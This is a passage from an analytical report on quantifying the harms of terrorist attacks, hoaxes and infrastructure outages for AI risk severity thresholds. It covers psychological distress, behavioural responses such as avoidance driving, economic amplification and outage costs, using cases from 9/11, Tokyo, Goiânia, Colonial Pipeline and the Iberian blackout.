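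PTSD rates fall slowly among direct victims of terrorist attacks. *Mental health following terrorist attacks* (Whalley and Brewin, 2007) compiles rates from many attacks. Six months after bombings in Paris and Oklahoma City, 39 per cent of direct victims in Paris and 31 per cent in Oklahoma City had probable PTSD. In the Paris group, 25 per cent still had it more than two and a half years after the attack.

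The longest follow-up, *Persistent mental and physical health impact of exposure to the September 11* (Jordan, Osahan and colleagues, 2019), covered nearly 36,000 rescue workers, residents and others directly exposed to the attacks in New York. About fifteen years later, some 14 per cent had probable PTSD. Participants volunteered for the study, and people who were ill may have been more likely to do so. Among those whom researchers found through lists of buildings and employers, the rate was 11.4 per cent. Even that lower rate would mean some 47,000 cases among the roughly 409,000 eligible people. Many of these people had breathed dust, lost friends or worked for months in the ruins, so fear alone doesn't account for their illness.

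Some people develop PTSD late. *Detecting genetic heterogeneities in response to trauma* cites a twelve-year study of World Trade Center responders in which 76 per cent stayed well, 7.5 per cent recovered, 4.4 per cent were ill throughout, and 12 per cent developed PTSD after a delay. A survey that stopped at six months could have missed many of the last group.

Still, most people do not become ill even when an attack or disaster affects them directly. In *Weighing the Costs of Disaster*, a review of this research, Bonanno, Brewin and colleagues (2010) conclude that severe psychological harm rarely affects more than 30 per cent of those exposed and usually affects far fewer, and that often more than half have only passing distress. They blame many of the higher estimates on small samples, lenient definitions or volunteers who don't represent the people affected. They also warn that debriefing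 everyone exposed, a popular form of early counselling, doesn't work and can do harm.

The 30 per cent ceiling is a rule of thumb. *A Community Study of the Psychological Effects of the Omagh Car Bomb* (Duffy, Bolton and colleagues, 2013) found probable PTSD in 58.5 per cent of respondents who had been in the street when the bomb exploded in Omagh, Northern Ireland. The questionnaire went to every household in the district, and the worst affected people may have been more likely to return it. But these respondents had also been much closer to the disaster than participants in disaster research usually are.

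Measured rates of resilience also depend on the threshold researchers choose. *Psychological resilience after disaster* (2006) defined resilience as having no more than one symptom of PTSD and found it in 65 per cent of 2,752 people in the New York area. The figure was at least a third even in the worst-affected groups. The other 35 per cent of the full sample had at least two symptoms, which is a large share given that most people in the area were never in danger.

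Nearly all of this evidence comes from single attacks, after which people had time to recover. Repeated attacks may not give them that time. During the second Palestinian intifada, a national survey in Israel, cited by Whalley and Brewin, found probable PTSD in 9.4 per cent of the general population, a rate close to Manhattan's in the first weeks after 11 September. However, there is some evidence that repeated exposure does not always increase distress, as Londoners with previous experience of terrorism were less likely than others to say that the 2005 bombings had made their view of the world more negative.

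### Distress through a screen

On 15 April 2013, two bombs at the Boston Marathon killed three people. Two to four weeks later, Holman, Garfin and Silver surveyed 4,675 adults in Boston, New York and the rest of the country (*Media's role in broadcasting acute stress following the Boston Marathon bombings*, 2014). About 4.5 per cent had high acute stress, meaning a cluster of severe symptoms in the first weeks after an event. People elsewhere in the United States were as likely to have it as people in Boston.

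Hours spent following media coverage predicted this stress better than closeness to the bombs did. People who had followed the coverage for six or more hours a day in the first week were nine times as likely to report high acute stress as those who had followed it least. Direct exposure did not predict high acute stress, although it was associated with somewhat higher scores on the full symptom scale. *Associations between News Media Coverage of the 11 September Attacks and Depression* found a similar level of news consumption among employees of New York businesses, who averaged 5.7 hours a day in the week after those attacks, up from 2.1 hours in the month before.

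Holman and colleagues counted people as directly exposed if someone close to them had been at the scene, and only about one in eight of this group had been at or near it themselves, so the result does not show that television is worse than being bombed. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since anxious people may watch more news. Silver acknowledged in The Conversation's *Media more stressful for some than witnessing Boston bombs* that the study does not show that coverage caused the stress. However, the study included data on most participants' mental health and viewing habits from before the attack, and adjusting for these hardly changed the result.

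Bonanno and colleagues are more cautious about remote effects. They accept that people far away may feel distress for a while, but expect more illness only among those who were already vulnerable or who lost someone in the disaster. The Boston findings are compatible with this, because a survey after two to four weeks can't distinguish passing distress from lasting illness. For an assessor, the main lesson from Boston is that an attack with three deaths can distress people across a continent. In a country of about 240 million adults, 4.5 per cent is nearly 11 million people. All of these surveys followed killings, so it is unknown whether an attack with no deaths could cause such widespread distress. Cyberattacks provide some evidence, which the section on outages covers.

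### Why mass panic is the wrong thing to expect

Sociologists have looked for panicking crowds in disasters since the 1950s and rarely found them. Enrico Quarantelli, a founder of disaster sociology, concluded that people flee in panic only when they believe they are about to be trapped, see a way out that may soon close, and feel that nobody around them can help. Most emergencies don't meet all three conditions. People look for their families, follow familiar routes and often leave too slowly.

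Even in a notorious "stampede", people may try to help one another. Eleven people died in a crush outside a rock concert in Cincinnati in 1979, and newspapers blamed a selfish mob. The sociologist Norris Johnson examined witnesses' statements to the police and found that many people had tried to help those around them until the pressure of the crowd made it impossible. John Drury and other psychologists collected accounts from survivors of the London bombings and likewise found many reports of strangers helping one another and few of selfish behaviour.

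This evidence is limited because survivors may not report pushing others aside. The finding also depends on the definition of panic, since sociologists don't count sensible behavior such as running from a fire. But it has held up in many kinds of disaster, and anyone whose threat model relies on mass panic needs to explain why the crowd in question would be an exception.

Panic attacks are much more common. Galea and colleagues counted New Yorkers as having had one if they reported four or more symptoms in the first few hours after the September 11 attacks. Probable PTSD later affected 21.5 per cent of those who had a panic attack and 4.2 per cent of those who did not. With an overall rate of probable PTSD of 7.4 per cent, these figures imply that nearly one New Yorker in five had a panic attack. Crowds in the city mostly behaved well, so calm behaviour is poor evidence that people are not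 suffering.

For these reasons, a threat model should replace "the attack causes mass panic" with estimates of how many people would be distressed, how badly and for how long, and a separate estimate of what they would do. After a report of poisoned water, for instance, 100,000 people might be frightened for two days and half of them might buy bottled water. Each purchase would be reasonable, even if together they emptied the shops. Assessors can check such estimates against past events, which they cannot do with "panic". The word can also lead officials to expect panic and delay a warning that people need.

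### Is a night of fear a severe harm?

The hypothetical reservoir hoax from the first section is a hard case because the terror lasts one night and nobody falls ill. Even if distress usually fades and most people recover without treatment, the hoax could still be a serious harm. Severity thresholds based on injuries count a broken arm whether or not it heals. The lack of a lasting illness reduces the harm but doesn't eliminate it, so its size depends on how bad the night was and how many people went through it.

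The previous section counted fear in person-days. Multiplying those by a weight makes them comparable with deaths:

total harm = people × days × weight

The weight runs from 0, for a day with no harm, to 1, for a day as bad as losing a day of life. Suppose one attack kills ten people who would each have lived another 40 years, a loss of 10 × 40 × 365 = 146,000 days. Another attack kills nobody but frightens two million people for one day. The harms are equal if the weight is 146,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 0.073, which means each frightened person would give up about an hour and three-quarters of life to avoid that day. A mother who believed she had poisoned her baby would probably give up much more, while a man who shrugged off the threat would give up nothing.

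In the reservoir case, the same calculation gives a loss of 20,000 days if 20,000 people are afraid for one day and fear has a weight of 1. That weight is absurdly high, yet the total is still less than the loss from two deaths. At a more plausible weight of 0.05, the total is 1,000 days, less than a tenth of the loss from one death. An attack at that weight would have to frighten 14.6 million people for a day, or about 490,000 people for a month, to equal the loss from 50 deaths.

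Lasting illness can outweigh brief fear. If 0.5 per cent of the two million frightened people developed a disorder that lasted a year, with a weight of 0.2, the total would be 10,000 × 365 × 0.2 = 730,000 days, equivalent to 50 deaths. In Manhattan, 0.6 per cent of adults had probable PTSD six months after 11 September, but about 2,800 people had died there, and a hoax would probably produce a far lower rate. Still, an assessor should put the most effort into estimating this percentage, because an error of a few tenths of a percentage point can matter more than all the brief fear.

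Some philosophers reject this kind of addition. T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician, Jones, who is getting painful electric shocks at a television station during a World Cup match. Rescuers can free him at once only by interrupting the broadcast. Scanlon thought they should interrupt it no matter how many people are watching, because no viewer loses anything comparable to what Jones suffers. By the same reasoning, no number of frightened nights could outweigh a death.

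Yet governments routinely weigh small harms to many people against deaths. Lower speed limits would save lives, but governments keep them higher to save millions of drivers a few minutes each. The cases seem to differ because Jones is a known person already in pain, whereas a speed limit spreads a small risk over everyone. Threat models cover attacks that haven't happened and victims who can't be identified, so they are closer to the speed limit case, and adding up small harms is defensible. By these calculations, one night's fear in a single town is a minor harm, but a month of fear among half a million people is comparable to an attack that kills fifty.

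## What frightened people do, and what it costs

Frightened people stay off trains, crowd into hospitals, refuse food from a region they think is poisoned, or move away. Officials close buildings and add security checks. These actions are the behavioural response to an attack. Nobody records how much sleep people lose, but traffic records, hospital files and company accounts show much of what people did, so researchers can express some of the harm in deaths and dollars. A severity bar that leaves out fear might therefore still count its consequences, if whoever applies it traces them far enough.

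### How a small event grows

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The radiation probably killed nobody, yet the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, led to stricter regulation and hardened opposition to nuclear power around the world. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) sought to explain how an event that experts consider minor can have such large effects. They borrowed the idea of amplification from communications theory, in which a transmitter can strengthen or weaken a signal before passing it on.

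Amplification has two stages in their account. First, information about the event passes through "stations", such as scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaigners and friends. Each station selects part of what it receives, interprets it and passes on a slightly different version. Concern tends to grow when coverage is heavy, when experts disagree in public, when reports are dramatic, and when the words call up frightening images, such as a mushroom cloud. Second, people act on their conclusions. They stop buying a product, sell their houses or demand new laws, and others react to those actions. Kasperson and colleagues compare the spread of these effects to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond.

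How far an event's effects spread depends partly on what people think it reveals about the future, which the framework calls its signal value. A train crash that kills many people may cause little disturbance, because people know roughly how trains work and how often they crash. But a small accident in a genetics laboratory may alarm a whole country if people take it as a sign that the scientists have lost control.

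Fear can also harm people who had nothing to do with the event that caused it. In the 1980s Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. French producers of the same cheese were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption from all producers fell by more than 25 per cent. Sometimes the reaction adds to the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although Kasperson and colleagues note that shutdown and restart are by far the riskiest phases of operation.

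Kasperson and colleagues think a strong public reaction can correct a technical estimate that was too narrow. They reject the implication of the word "amplification" that experts know the true size of a risk and the public exaggerates it, and they point out that people also underreact, for example to radon gas in their homes. An assessor therefore shouldn't treat every secondary effect as a loss. The fall in cheese sales hurt French farmers for no good reason, but a safety rule that prevents the next accident may be worth its cost.

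The framework has limited use for prediction. A later review, *The social amplification of risk framework*, calls it "a conceptual framework and not a theory". It gives an assessor a list of things to look for but no way to calculate how large the effects will be. There is some evidence that the effects follow a pattern. *Social amplification of risk*, an analysis of 128 hazard events, concluded that amplification substantially shaped their social and economic impacts and varied systematically with the characteristics of the hazard. Some effects can also last longer than others. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes a case in which people's fear of genetically modified food declined as news coverage did, but they continued to see fewer benefits in it for at least a year.

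### Deaths on the road after September 11

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer made the best-known estimate of deaths from avoidance. He hypothesized that many Americans stopped flying after 11 September 2001, that some of them drove instead, and that some of those drivers died, because driving is far more dangerous. He cites an estimate that driving 12 miles carries about the same risk of death as a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles.

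In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, Gigerenzer (2006) tested each step with national statistics. Passenger miles flown were 20 per cent lower in October 2001 than a year earlier, 17 per cent lower in November and 12 per cent lower in December. No one records how many people drive because they are afraid to fly, so he looked at the miles Americans drove, both overall and on rural interstate highways, which carry much of the long-distance traffic.

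| Period | Change in miles driven on all roads, from a year earlier | Change on rural interstates |
|---|---|---|
| January–August 2001 | +0.9% | +1.0% |
| October–December 2001 | +2.8% | +5.2% |
| January–March 2002 | +3.1% | +3.7% |
| April–September 2002 | +2.9% | +2.2% |
| October 2002–March 2003 | +0.5% | −0.2% |

He then compared the number of fatal crashes in each month with that month's average for 1996 to 2000, adding nine to each average because fatal crashes were already slightly above average in early 2001. From October 2001 to September 2002, there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than this baseline. At 1.06 deaths per crash, that is 1,595 deaths, about six times the number of passengers killed on the four planes (256). His first estimate, reported in Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll*, covered only the last three months of 2001.

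The timing fits his hypothesis well, but not as well as he suggests. He reads the last row of the table as a return to normal after a year, but that row compares the winter of 2002–03 with the previous winter, when driving was already unusually high. If Americans had gone back to their old trend, total mileage should have fallen by about 1 per cent. Instead it rose slightly. Fatal crashes did return to their baseline, so something besides mileage seems to have affected them.

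Critics also questioned the inference from national totals. One reply to his original article was titled *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?* An ecological fallacy is a mistaken conclusion about individuals drawn from figures for a group. Air travel can fall and road deaths can rise in the same months even if the people who died had not given up flying. Gigerenzer himself calls his number an estimate and says he can't rule out every other explanation.

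Later researchers mostly agree that road deaths rose but disagree about why. Economists who allowed for weather, road conditions and long-term trends estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001 and as many as 2,300 in all, which is more than Gigerenzer found. But the increase in driving explained only about 185 of the 327. Stress may account for some of the rest. In the last three months of 2001, deaths per mile driven rose by 4.2 per cent across the country and by 10.7 per cent in the Northeast, where people were closest to the attacks and probably most upset. One research team found a rise in deaths only in the Northeast and blamed it on stressed people driving badly. A state-by-state comparison that Gigerenzer co-wrote found increases in the Midwest too. Driving had risen most in states with plenty of highway per inhabitant, and the amount of highway mattered more than closeness to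 New York.

Another explanation is that new security checks made short flights slower and more expensive, which gave people a reason to drive even if they weren't afraid to fly. Schneier (2013), in *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11*, quotes an estimate that this caused 500 or more road deaths a year. Those deaths would result from the official reaction, and they could continue long after passengers stopped being afraid. The checks may also have prevented attacks, so the estimate alone doesn't show that they were a mistake.

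After attacks in Europe, people also avoided the type of transport that terrorists had bombed, with different results. *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* examined the March 2004 bombing of commuter trains in Madrid, which killed about 200 people. Spaniards took fewer trains for about two months, but they didn't drive more, and road deaths did not rise. Gigerenzer suggests this was because Spain had less of a car culture, better public transport and long experience of terrorism. After the July 2005 bombings in London, the psychologists Peter Ayton, Samantha Murray and James Hampton found that people used the Underground less and cycled more. They estimated 214 additional cycling casualties over six months, a 15 per cent increase, and detected no increase in car accidents.

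Avoidance therefore kills people when the alternative is more dangerous than what they avoid, and an assessor can often identify that alternative in advance. If Gigerenzer's estimate is even roughly right, the indirect deaths after September 11 were many times the 50 that OpenAI uses as its threshold. But those attacks killed nearly 3,000 people directly, so we need to look at smaller events to see whether an attack that kills few people can also provoke an expensive response.

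### Three events with few deaths

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. In March 1995 members of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. In 1987 scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took a radioactive source from an abandoned clinic, and people who did not know what it was spread the material through several neighbourhoods.

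| Event | Deaths | People who needed attention | Confirmed physical effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 | more than 30,000 started antibiotics | 22 infected, including those who died |
| Tokyo subway, 1995 | 12 to 14 | about 5,500 sought care | disputed |
| Goiânia, 1987 | 4 | about 112,000 screened | 249 contaminated |

After the anthrax letters, health officials advised about 10,000 people to take antibiotics for 60 days, and fewer than half finished the course. The precaution was mostly sensible medicine rather than panic, since nobody could tell at first who had inhaled spores. The researchers Ketra Schmitt and Nicholas Zacchia later estimated that decontamination cost about $320 million. A postal centre in Washington stayed closed for more than two years. The Florida building where the first victim had worked stood empty for longer, and a developer bought it in 2003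 for a reported $40,000 and took on the cleanup.

The first section set the bar for severe harm at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The deadliest anthrax attack in American history killed five people, so whether it counts as severe depends on which costs the assessor includes. A narrower estimate of $320 million is well below the bar, but an FBI estimate of the total damage exceeded $1 billion.

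Hoaxes added to the burden. By the middle of October 2001, the FBI had responded to more than 2,300 suspected incidents in about two weeks, nearly all of them false alarms or pranks. One man, Clayton Waagner, sent more than 500 letters with harmless powder to abortion clinics that autumn. After a real attack, a hoax can cause disruption even if people doubt it, as long as it is hard to dismiss. A clinic manager may be almost sure that the powder is flour and still have to evacuate the building and wait for a laboratory to test it. The section on terrorists' aims was therefore too strict in treating a hoax as successful only if people believe it.

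Death tolls for the Tokyo subway attack differ because some victims died later or entered the official count later. Early reports give 12, later official ones 13, and the figure of 14 includes a woman who died in 2020 after 25 years with severe brain damage. About 5,500 people went to some 280 hospitals and clinics. Ambulances carried 688 of them, and most of the others walked, took taxis or got lifts from strangers.

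After the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, probably fewer patients were unharmed than the roughly 4,000 whom many writers call the "worried well", meaning frightened but uninjured. St Luke's International Hospital classed 528 of its 640 first-day patients as mild cases, but its doctors used that label for people with eye symptoms, which sarin causes even at low doses. Japanese authorities later counted more than 6,000 injured. A commuter with dim vision who had just left a poisoned train was right to go to hospital, and only an examination could show whether he was seriously ill.

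The rush to hospital also caused physical harm. Patients arrived with traces of sarin on their clothes, and nearly a quarter of the St Luke's staff who answered a survey reported having symptoms. The attack reaches about a quarter of the threshold if only deaths count, but definitions used in AI risk assessment often count casualties, which would include more than a thousand injuries even on a cautious reading.

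In Goiânia, the authorities screened about 112,000 people for radiation, many of them in the city's football stadium, and found contamination in 249, or about one in 450. About 5,000 of the first 60,000 people in the queue reportedly had rashes, vomiting or diarrhoea, which can be symptoms of radiation sickness, but none of the 5,000 was contaminated. Fear had caused real symptoms, which only a radiation detector could distinguish from those of radiation sickness.

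Other Brazilians shunned the city. Hotels elsewhere turned its residents away, and some airline pilots refused to carry them. Within a couple of weeks the wholesale value of the surrounding state's farm produce had reportedly fallen by half, although the produce was not contaminated. Protesters threw stones at the burial of a six-year-old victim because they feared that her body would poison the ground. Estimates of the total economic damage are rough, because inflation in Brazil was above 200 per cent that year and buyers who avoid a product for a few weeks may buy some of it later.

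About 28,000 people were screened per death in Goiânia, compared with roughly 400 in Tokyo. Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, considers low-level radiation especially prone to amplification because it is invisible, many people associate it with cancer and nuclear war, and they can't judge for themselves whether they are safe. But the difference also reflects the authorities' decision to offer screening to the whole city in Goiânia, whereas people in Tokyo had to decide to go to hospital.

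### A dirty bomb in Los Angeles

A dirty bomb is a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. In a US Department of Homeland Security planning scenario, one kills 180 people and seriously injures 270. The economist James Giesecke, the risk researcher William Burns and others used this scenario to estimate what fear might cost if the bomb went off in Los Angeles's financial district and officials closed the area for 30 days.

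The team's working paper, *Assessment of the Regional Economic Impacts of Catastrophic Events* (Giesecke, Burns and colleagues, 2010), estimated people's reactions from earlier research about wages, house prices and contaminated food. The published version (Giesecke, Burns and colleagues, 2012) also used a survey. Researchers showed 625 people across the United States a mock newspaper article and newscasts about the attack, then asked how they would behave. According to CREATE, the University of Southern California centre behind much of the project, 41 per cent would still not consider shopping or eating in the district after six months. On average, employees would want 25 per cent more pay to return to work there.

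The researchers translated such answers into changes in wages and prices and entered them in a computable general equilibrium model. This kind of model represents an economy as a set of connected markets and calculates how a disturbance in any of them changes output, wages and prices. Theirs divided the economy of Los Angeles County into 436 industries. If workers demand higher pay, for example, firms' costs go up, customers buy less, and the firms need fewer workers and less office space.

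The researchers modelled two kinds of disturbance. "Resource loss" covered the dead and injured and the business firms lost while the district was closed. "Behavioural effects" covered the extra pay workers would demand, the extra return investors would want and the discounts customers would expect. In the published version, the attack cost the region nearly $16 billion over a decade, of which just over $1 billion was immediate damage. In *RDD Attack on Los Angeles*, Burns puts the ratio at about $15 of behavioural loss for every dollar of resource loss.

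The working paper arrived at a ratio of about 8, and its arithmetic is easier to follow. Resource loss cuts the county's output by $1.9 billion in the first year, almost all of it because of the closure. Fear costs only $35 million that year, since the offices and workers are already there. But later investors put their money elsewhere and people move away, until the county produces about $3 billion a year less than it would have done. The authors assume that the annual loss rises in a straight line to that peak in year five, then falls to nothing by year ten:

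behavioural loss = $15.35 billion

ratio = 15.35 ÷ 1.90 ≈ 8.1

The paper's duration is a guess made for the sake of argument. If the loss peaked in year two and ended in year five, the same formula would give about $7.7 billion, and the ratio would fall to about 4.

The estimate also depends almost entirely on investors, who account for $2.9 billion of the $3 billion annual loss at the peak. The working paper assumes that they would want a return about a fifth higher than before, a figure it derives from a 15 per cent fall in house prices in a place with an unexplained outbreak of childhood leukaemia. The studies it considered found falls ranging from zero to 36 per cent. The behaviour of home buyers worried about their children may be a poor guide to how property companies would respond to a terrorist attack.

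The direct loss looks small because the model counts only the work that the victims would have done, which values 180 deaths at $7.5 million, or about $42,000 each. American regulators usually value preventing a death at around $10 million. At that value, the deaths would add $1.8 billion to the direct loss and cut the ratio from about 8 to about 4, or to about 2 if fear also faded in five years. Adding the two figures mixes a measure of welfare with a measure of economic output, but a ratio that treats a death as a year's lost wages isn't suitable for comparing the harm from fear with the harm from deaths.

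Two further limits affect the estimates in different ways. The model covers only one county, and the national loss would be smaller if investors who avoid Los Angeles built in San Diego instead. The working paper also leaves out firms' ability to relocate. About 95 per cent of businesses in the World Trade Center area survived by moving, and if Los Angeles firms could do the same, the direct loss would shrink more than the behavioural loss.

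The survey has its own weakness, because people who imagine an attack may poorly predict what they would do after one. The working paper had assumed that workers would want 0.25 per cent more pay, a hundredth of what respondents asked for. The survey is more convincing as a comparison between disasters. Burns reports that respondents also read about an earthquake near Los Angeles that killed 195 people, slightly more than the bomb did, and were much less reluctant to visit or do business there than after the bomb. Since the death tolls were nearly equal, something else about the events, such as the dread of radiation, must explain the difference.

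Estimates based on a real attack also vary widely. Giesecke and colleagues cite one that the United States lost nearly $400 billion in output because Americans flew and travelled less after September 11. Their co-author Adam Rose and others allowed for an existing decline in air travel and arrived at about $100 billion. Even that lower figure was more than 80 per cent of the economic losses they attributed to the attack on the World Trade Center. Behavioural losses can thus be larger than direct ones, but a multiplier of 15 or 8 is far too uncertain for an assessor to apply to other attacks.

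### What good communication can prevent

Burns and his colleagues conclude from the Los Angeles study that governments should invest in communicating about risk. Their model shows how much money would be at stake if this worked, but it doesn't test whether it would. The evidence on communication is better for some kinds of loss than for others.

The evidence is strongest for what people do in the first hours and days. In a field experiment in Britain, Holly Carter, John Drury and others put volunteers through a mass decontamination exercise. Volunteers got through it more efficiently and with less confusion when responders explained why the process mattered and gave clear practical instructions than when responders explained little. Similar instructions might have reduced the spread of sarin to hospital staff in Tokyo, although people who fear they have been poisoned may respond differently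 from volunteers who know they have not.

Explanation may also limit unnecessary demand for medical care. In 2006 someone used radioactive polonium to kill Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian intelligence officer, and left traces of it in hotels and restaurants around London. James Rubin and other researchers surveyed 1,000 Londoners and found that only about 12 per cent thought their own health was at risk. Those who saw the killing as espionage aimed at one man were less worried than those who suspected terrorism. London had no queues on the scale of those in Goiânia. Official messages may have helped, but people are also easier to reassure when they have no reason to think they were the target.

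The case for reassurance is weaker when the harm comes from avoidance. Gigerenzer proposes telling the public how the risks of driving and flying compare, and expects this to change some people's behaviour, but offers no trial of it. Spain avoided extra road deaths without any such campaign, apparently because people had safer ways to travel, so running more trains or shortening airport queues might save more lives than telling people about the risks. Reassurance would not prevent road deaths that result from security delays, since those drivers are avoiding the queue.

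Stigma seems hardest to prevent. After the Chernobyl nuclear disaster in 1986, the price of Swedish reindeer meat fell by 54 per cent within the year, even though the government inspected the meat and removed what was contaminated. Kasperson and colleagues cite the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. They also doubt that reassuring claims can cancel out frightening ones. The volume of coverage can itself increase concern, so a campaign of reassurance might add to it.

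Thorough cleaning might reduce fear more than words would, but Giesecke and colleagues calculate that keeping the financial district closed for another month would cost about $1.9 billion. They assume that fear of lingering radiation causes half of the behavioural loss, and that this half is worth about $6 billion in today's money. The extra month would be worthwhile only if it removed at least 31 per cent of that $6 billion. Los Angeles officials told them to expect arguments about how to clean the area, and public disputes between experts tend to increase concern. Settling those arguments before an attack could therefore reduce both the cost of the closure and the losses from fear.

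Reassurance can also be wrong. In October 2001 American health officials believed sealed letters were unlikely to release dangerous amounts of anthrax, and let the postal centre in Washington stay open for several days after a contaminated letter had passed through it. Two of its workers died, and they would have been safer with an earlier warning, even a frightening one.

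## Outages and the loss of essential services

People lose access to a service during an outage, whereas commuters who avoided the trains after the Madrid bombing could still have taken one. Disruption is also better recorded than fear, since grid operators log when the power failed and airlines log how many flights they cancelled.

### How to measure an outage

The size of a disruption depends on how many people it affects, how long it lasts, which service stops, and how much of the loss people can make up later. A shopper whose card fails on Sunday can buy the same shoes on Monday and loses almost nothing, but a patient who waits two extra months for a cancer operation may suffer harm that later treatment can't undo.

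Electricity companies measure an outage by multiplying the number of customers without power by the hours each goes without it. If 10,000 customers lose power for five hours, the outage comes to 50,000 customer-hours. Regulators divide this total by the company's number of customers to get an average, which would be half an hour for a company with 100,000 customers. A "customer" is one metered connection, so a holiday cottage counts the same as a hospital. The method also treats a one-hour outage for 50,000 homes as equal to a fifty-hour outage for 1,000 homes, though only the longer outage ruins frozen food.

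Economists price outages using the value of lost load, roughly the compensation customers would want for each unit of electricity they didn't get. In 2013 the consultancy London Economics surveyed British households and small businesses and estimated this value at about £17,000 per megawatt-hour at winter peak times, around a hundred times what households paid for electricity.

The method works on a real attack. In December 2015 hackers cut the power from three Ukrainian utilities, which Allianz (2026), the insurer, describes as the first known power outage caused by a malicious cyberattack. About 225,000 customers lost electricity for up to six hours. If each would have used half a kilowatt on average:

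225,000 customers × 6 hours = 1.35 million customer-hours

1.35 million × 0.5 kilowatts = 675 megawatt-hours

675 × £17,000 ≈ £11.5 million

The estimated loss is about $15 million, less than 2 per cent of the $1 billion in the usual severity threshold. This estimate is probably too high for Ukraine, where incomes were much lower than in Britain. The value of lost load also rises with how much electricity people use, not how badly they need it. A home ventilator uses very little, so its failure adds almost nothing to the total.

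### Three large outages

An outage causes direct losses for the operator whose system failed and knock-on losses for everyone who depended on that system. The knock-on losses can be much larger, as three well-documented cases show, though AI played no known part in any of them.

| Outage | Direct loss | Knock-on loss | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | $4.4 million ransom, plus tens of millions to restore systems | more than 10,000 filling stations without fuel | none officially attributed |
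| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 8.5 million computers disabled | about $5.4 billion for the largest American companies | no official count |
| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | Spain's and Portugal's grids shut down | about €1.6 billion in Spain, by an employers' estimate | at least eight in early reports |

Colonial Pipeline carries almost half of the fuel used on the American East Coast. When criminals attacked its computers with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, the company chose to shut down the pipeline. Its chief executive told the Senate that he wanted to stop the attack from spreading to the systems that control the flow of fuel. The pipeline stayed closed for five days.

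Drivers emptied many of the filling stations. Allianz calls this panic buying, though modest extra purchases are enough to empty the pumps. If drivers normally use a gallon and a half a day and each buys an extra four and a half gallons over two days, stations have to supply seven and a half gallons per driver instead of three, and no station keeps enough fuel for that. At the peak, about 70 per cent of stations in North Carolina had no fuel. Stations also ran out in parts of Florida, which gets most of its fuel by sea, so the closed pipeline can't account for all of the shortage. Drivers' extra purchases made the disruption larger and spread it to more places.

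On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent its customers a faulty update that made Windows computers crash. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its loss at $500 million. Parametrix, an insurer, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost about $5.4 billion. An assessor who counted only those 78 minutes would have missed nearly all of this harm. Microsoft estimated that the crash affected less than 1 per cent of Windows computers, but these included machines at airlines, banks and hospitals.

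The Iberian blackout began at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, when voltage on the Spanish grid rose too high and power plants disconnected one after another to prevent damage. In about five seconds, Spain lost 15 gigawatts of generation, about 60 per cent of what the country was using. Nearly 60 million people live in Spain and mainland Portugal. Grid operators did not finish restoring the network until the early hours of the next morning. Investigators found no sign of a cyberattack. The early death count included a family killed by generator fumes and people who depended on electric breathing equipment.

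Estimates of the cost depend on which losses they include. Spain was using about 25 gigawatts before the failure. If customers lost that supply for eight hours on average, they went without 200,000 megawatt-hours, worth about €4 billion at the British value of lost load. The employers' figure of €1.6 billion covers lost production. Most of the difference is presumably inconvenience, such as sitting in a stopped train or climbing twelve flights of stairs, which people would pay to avoid but companies don't record in their accounts.

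The two costliest outages in the table were not attacks, but a cyberattack that kills nobody can also cost more than $1 billion. In 2025 one halted production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated that it cost the economy £1.9 billion across about 5,000 organisations. Some large disruptions therefore meet the monetary half of the bar, if it counts lost business. Attacks on services that earn little money, such as ambulances and water, are the least likely to meet it.

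### Deaths that nobody counted at the time

An outage can seem less deadly than it is. If a man with heart disease dies while climbing the stairs because the elevator has no power, his death certificate gives heart disease as the cause. To estimate how many such deaths occurred, epidemiologists calculate excess deaths, the number of people who died during the outage minus the number expected to die at that time of year.

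In August 2003 a blackout hit the north-eastern United States, and early reports blamed it for six deaths in New York City. *Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) compared the city's daily deaths with those on similar days, allowing for the weather. Deaths from accidents had more than doubled and deaths from disease had risen by 25 per cent, for a total of about 90 excess deaths. The blackout would meet a threshold of 50 deaths only under this later estimate.

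The Texas power failures of February 2021 show a similar gap. The state eventually attributed 246 deaths to the winter storm, while a BuzzFeed News analysis estimated about 700, with a range from 426 to 978. Cold and icy roads would have caused some of these deaths even without power cuts. Nobody can fully separate the deaths caused by the storm from those caused by the power cuts, because the cuts left many houses freezing.

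Ransomware attacks on hospitals provide evidence about deliberate harm. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2023) uses records from Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people, to compare hospitals before and after attacks between 2016 and 2021. Patient numbers fell by roughly a fifth in the first week. Among Medicare patients already in hospital when an attack began, about 4 in 100 died there, compared with the usual 3 in 100. The paper estimates that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 of these patients. That total is close to the bar for a single incident, but it is spread over dozens of attacks, none of which came near the bar alone. The estimate also omits younger patients and anyone who went elsewhere.

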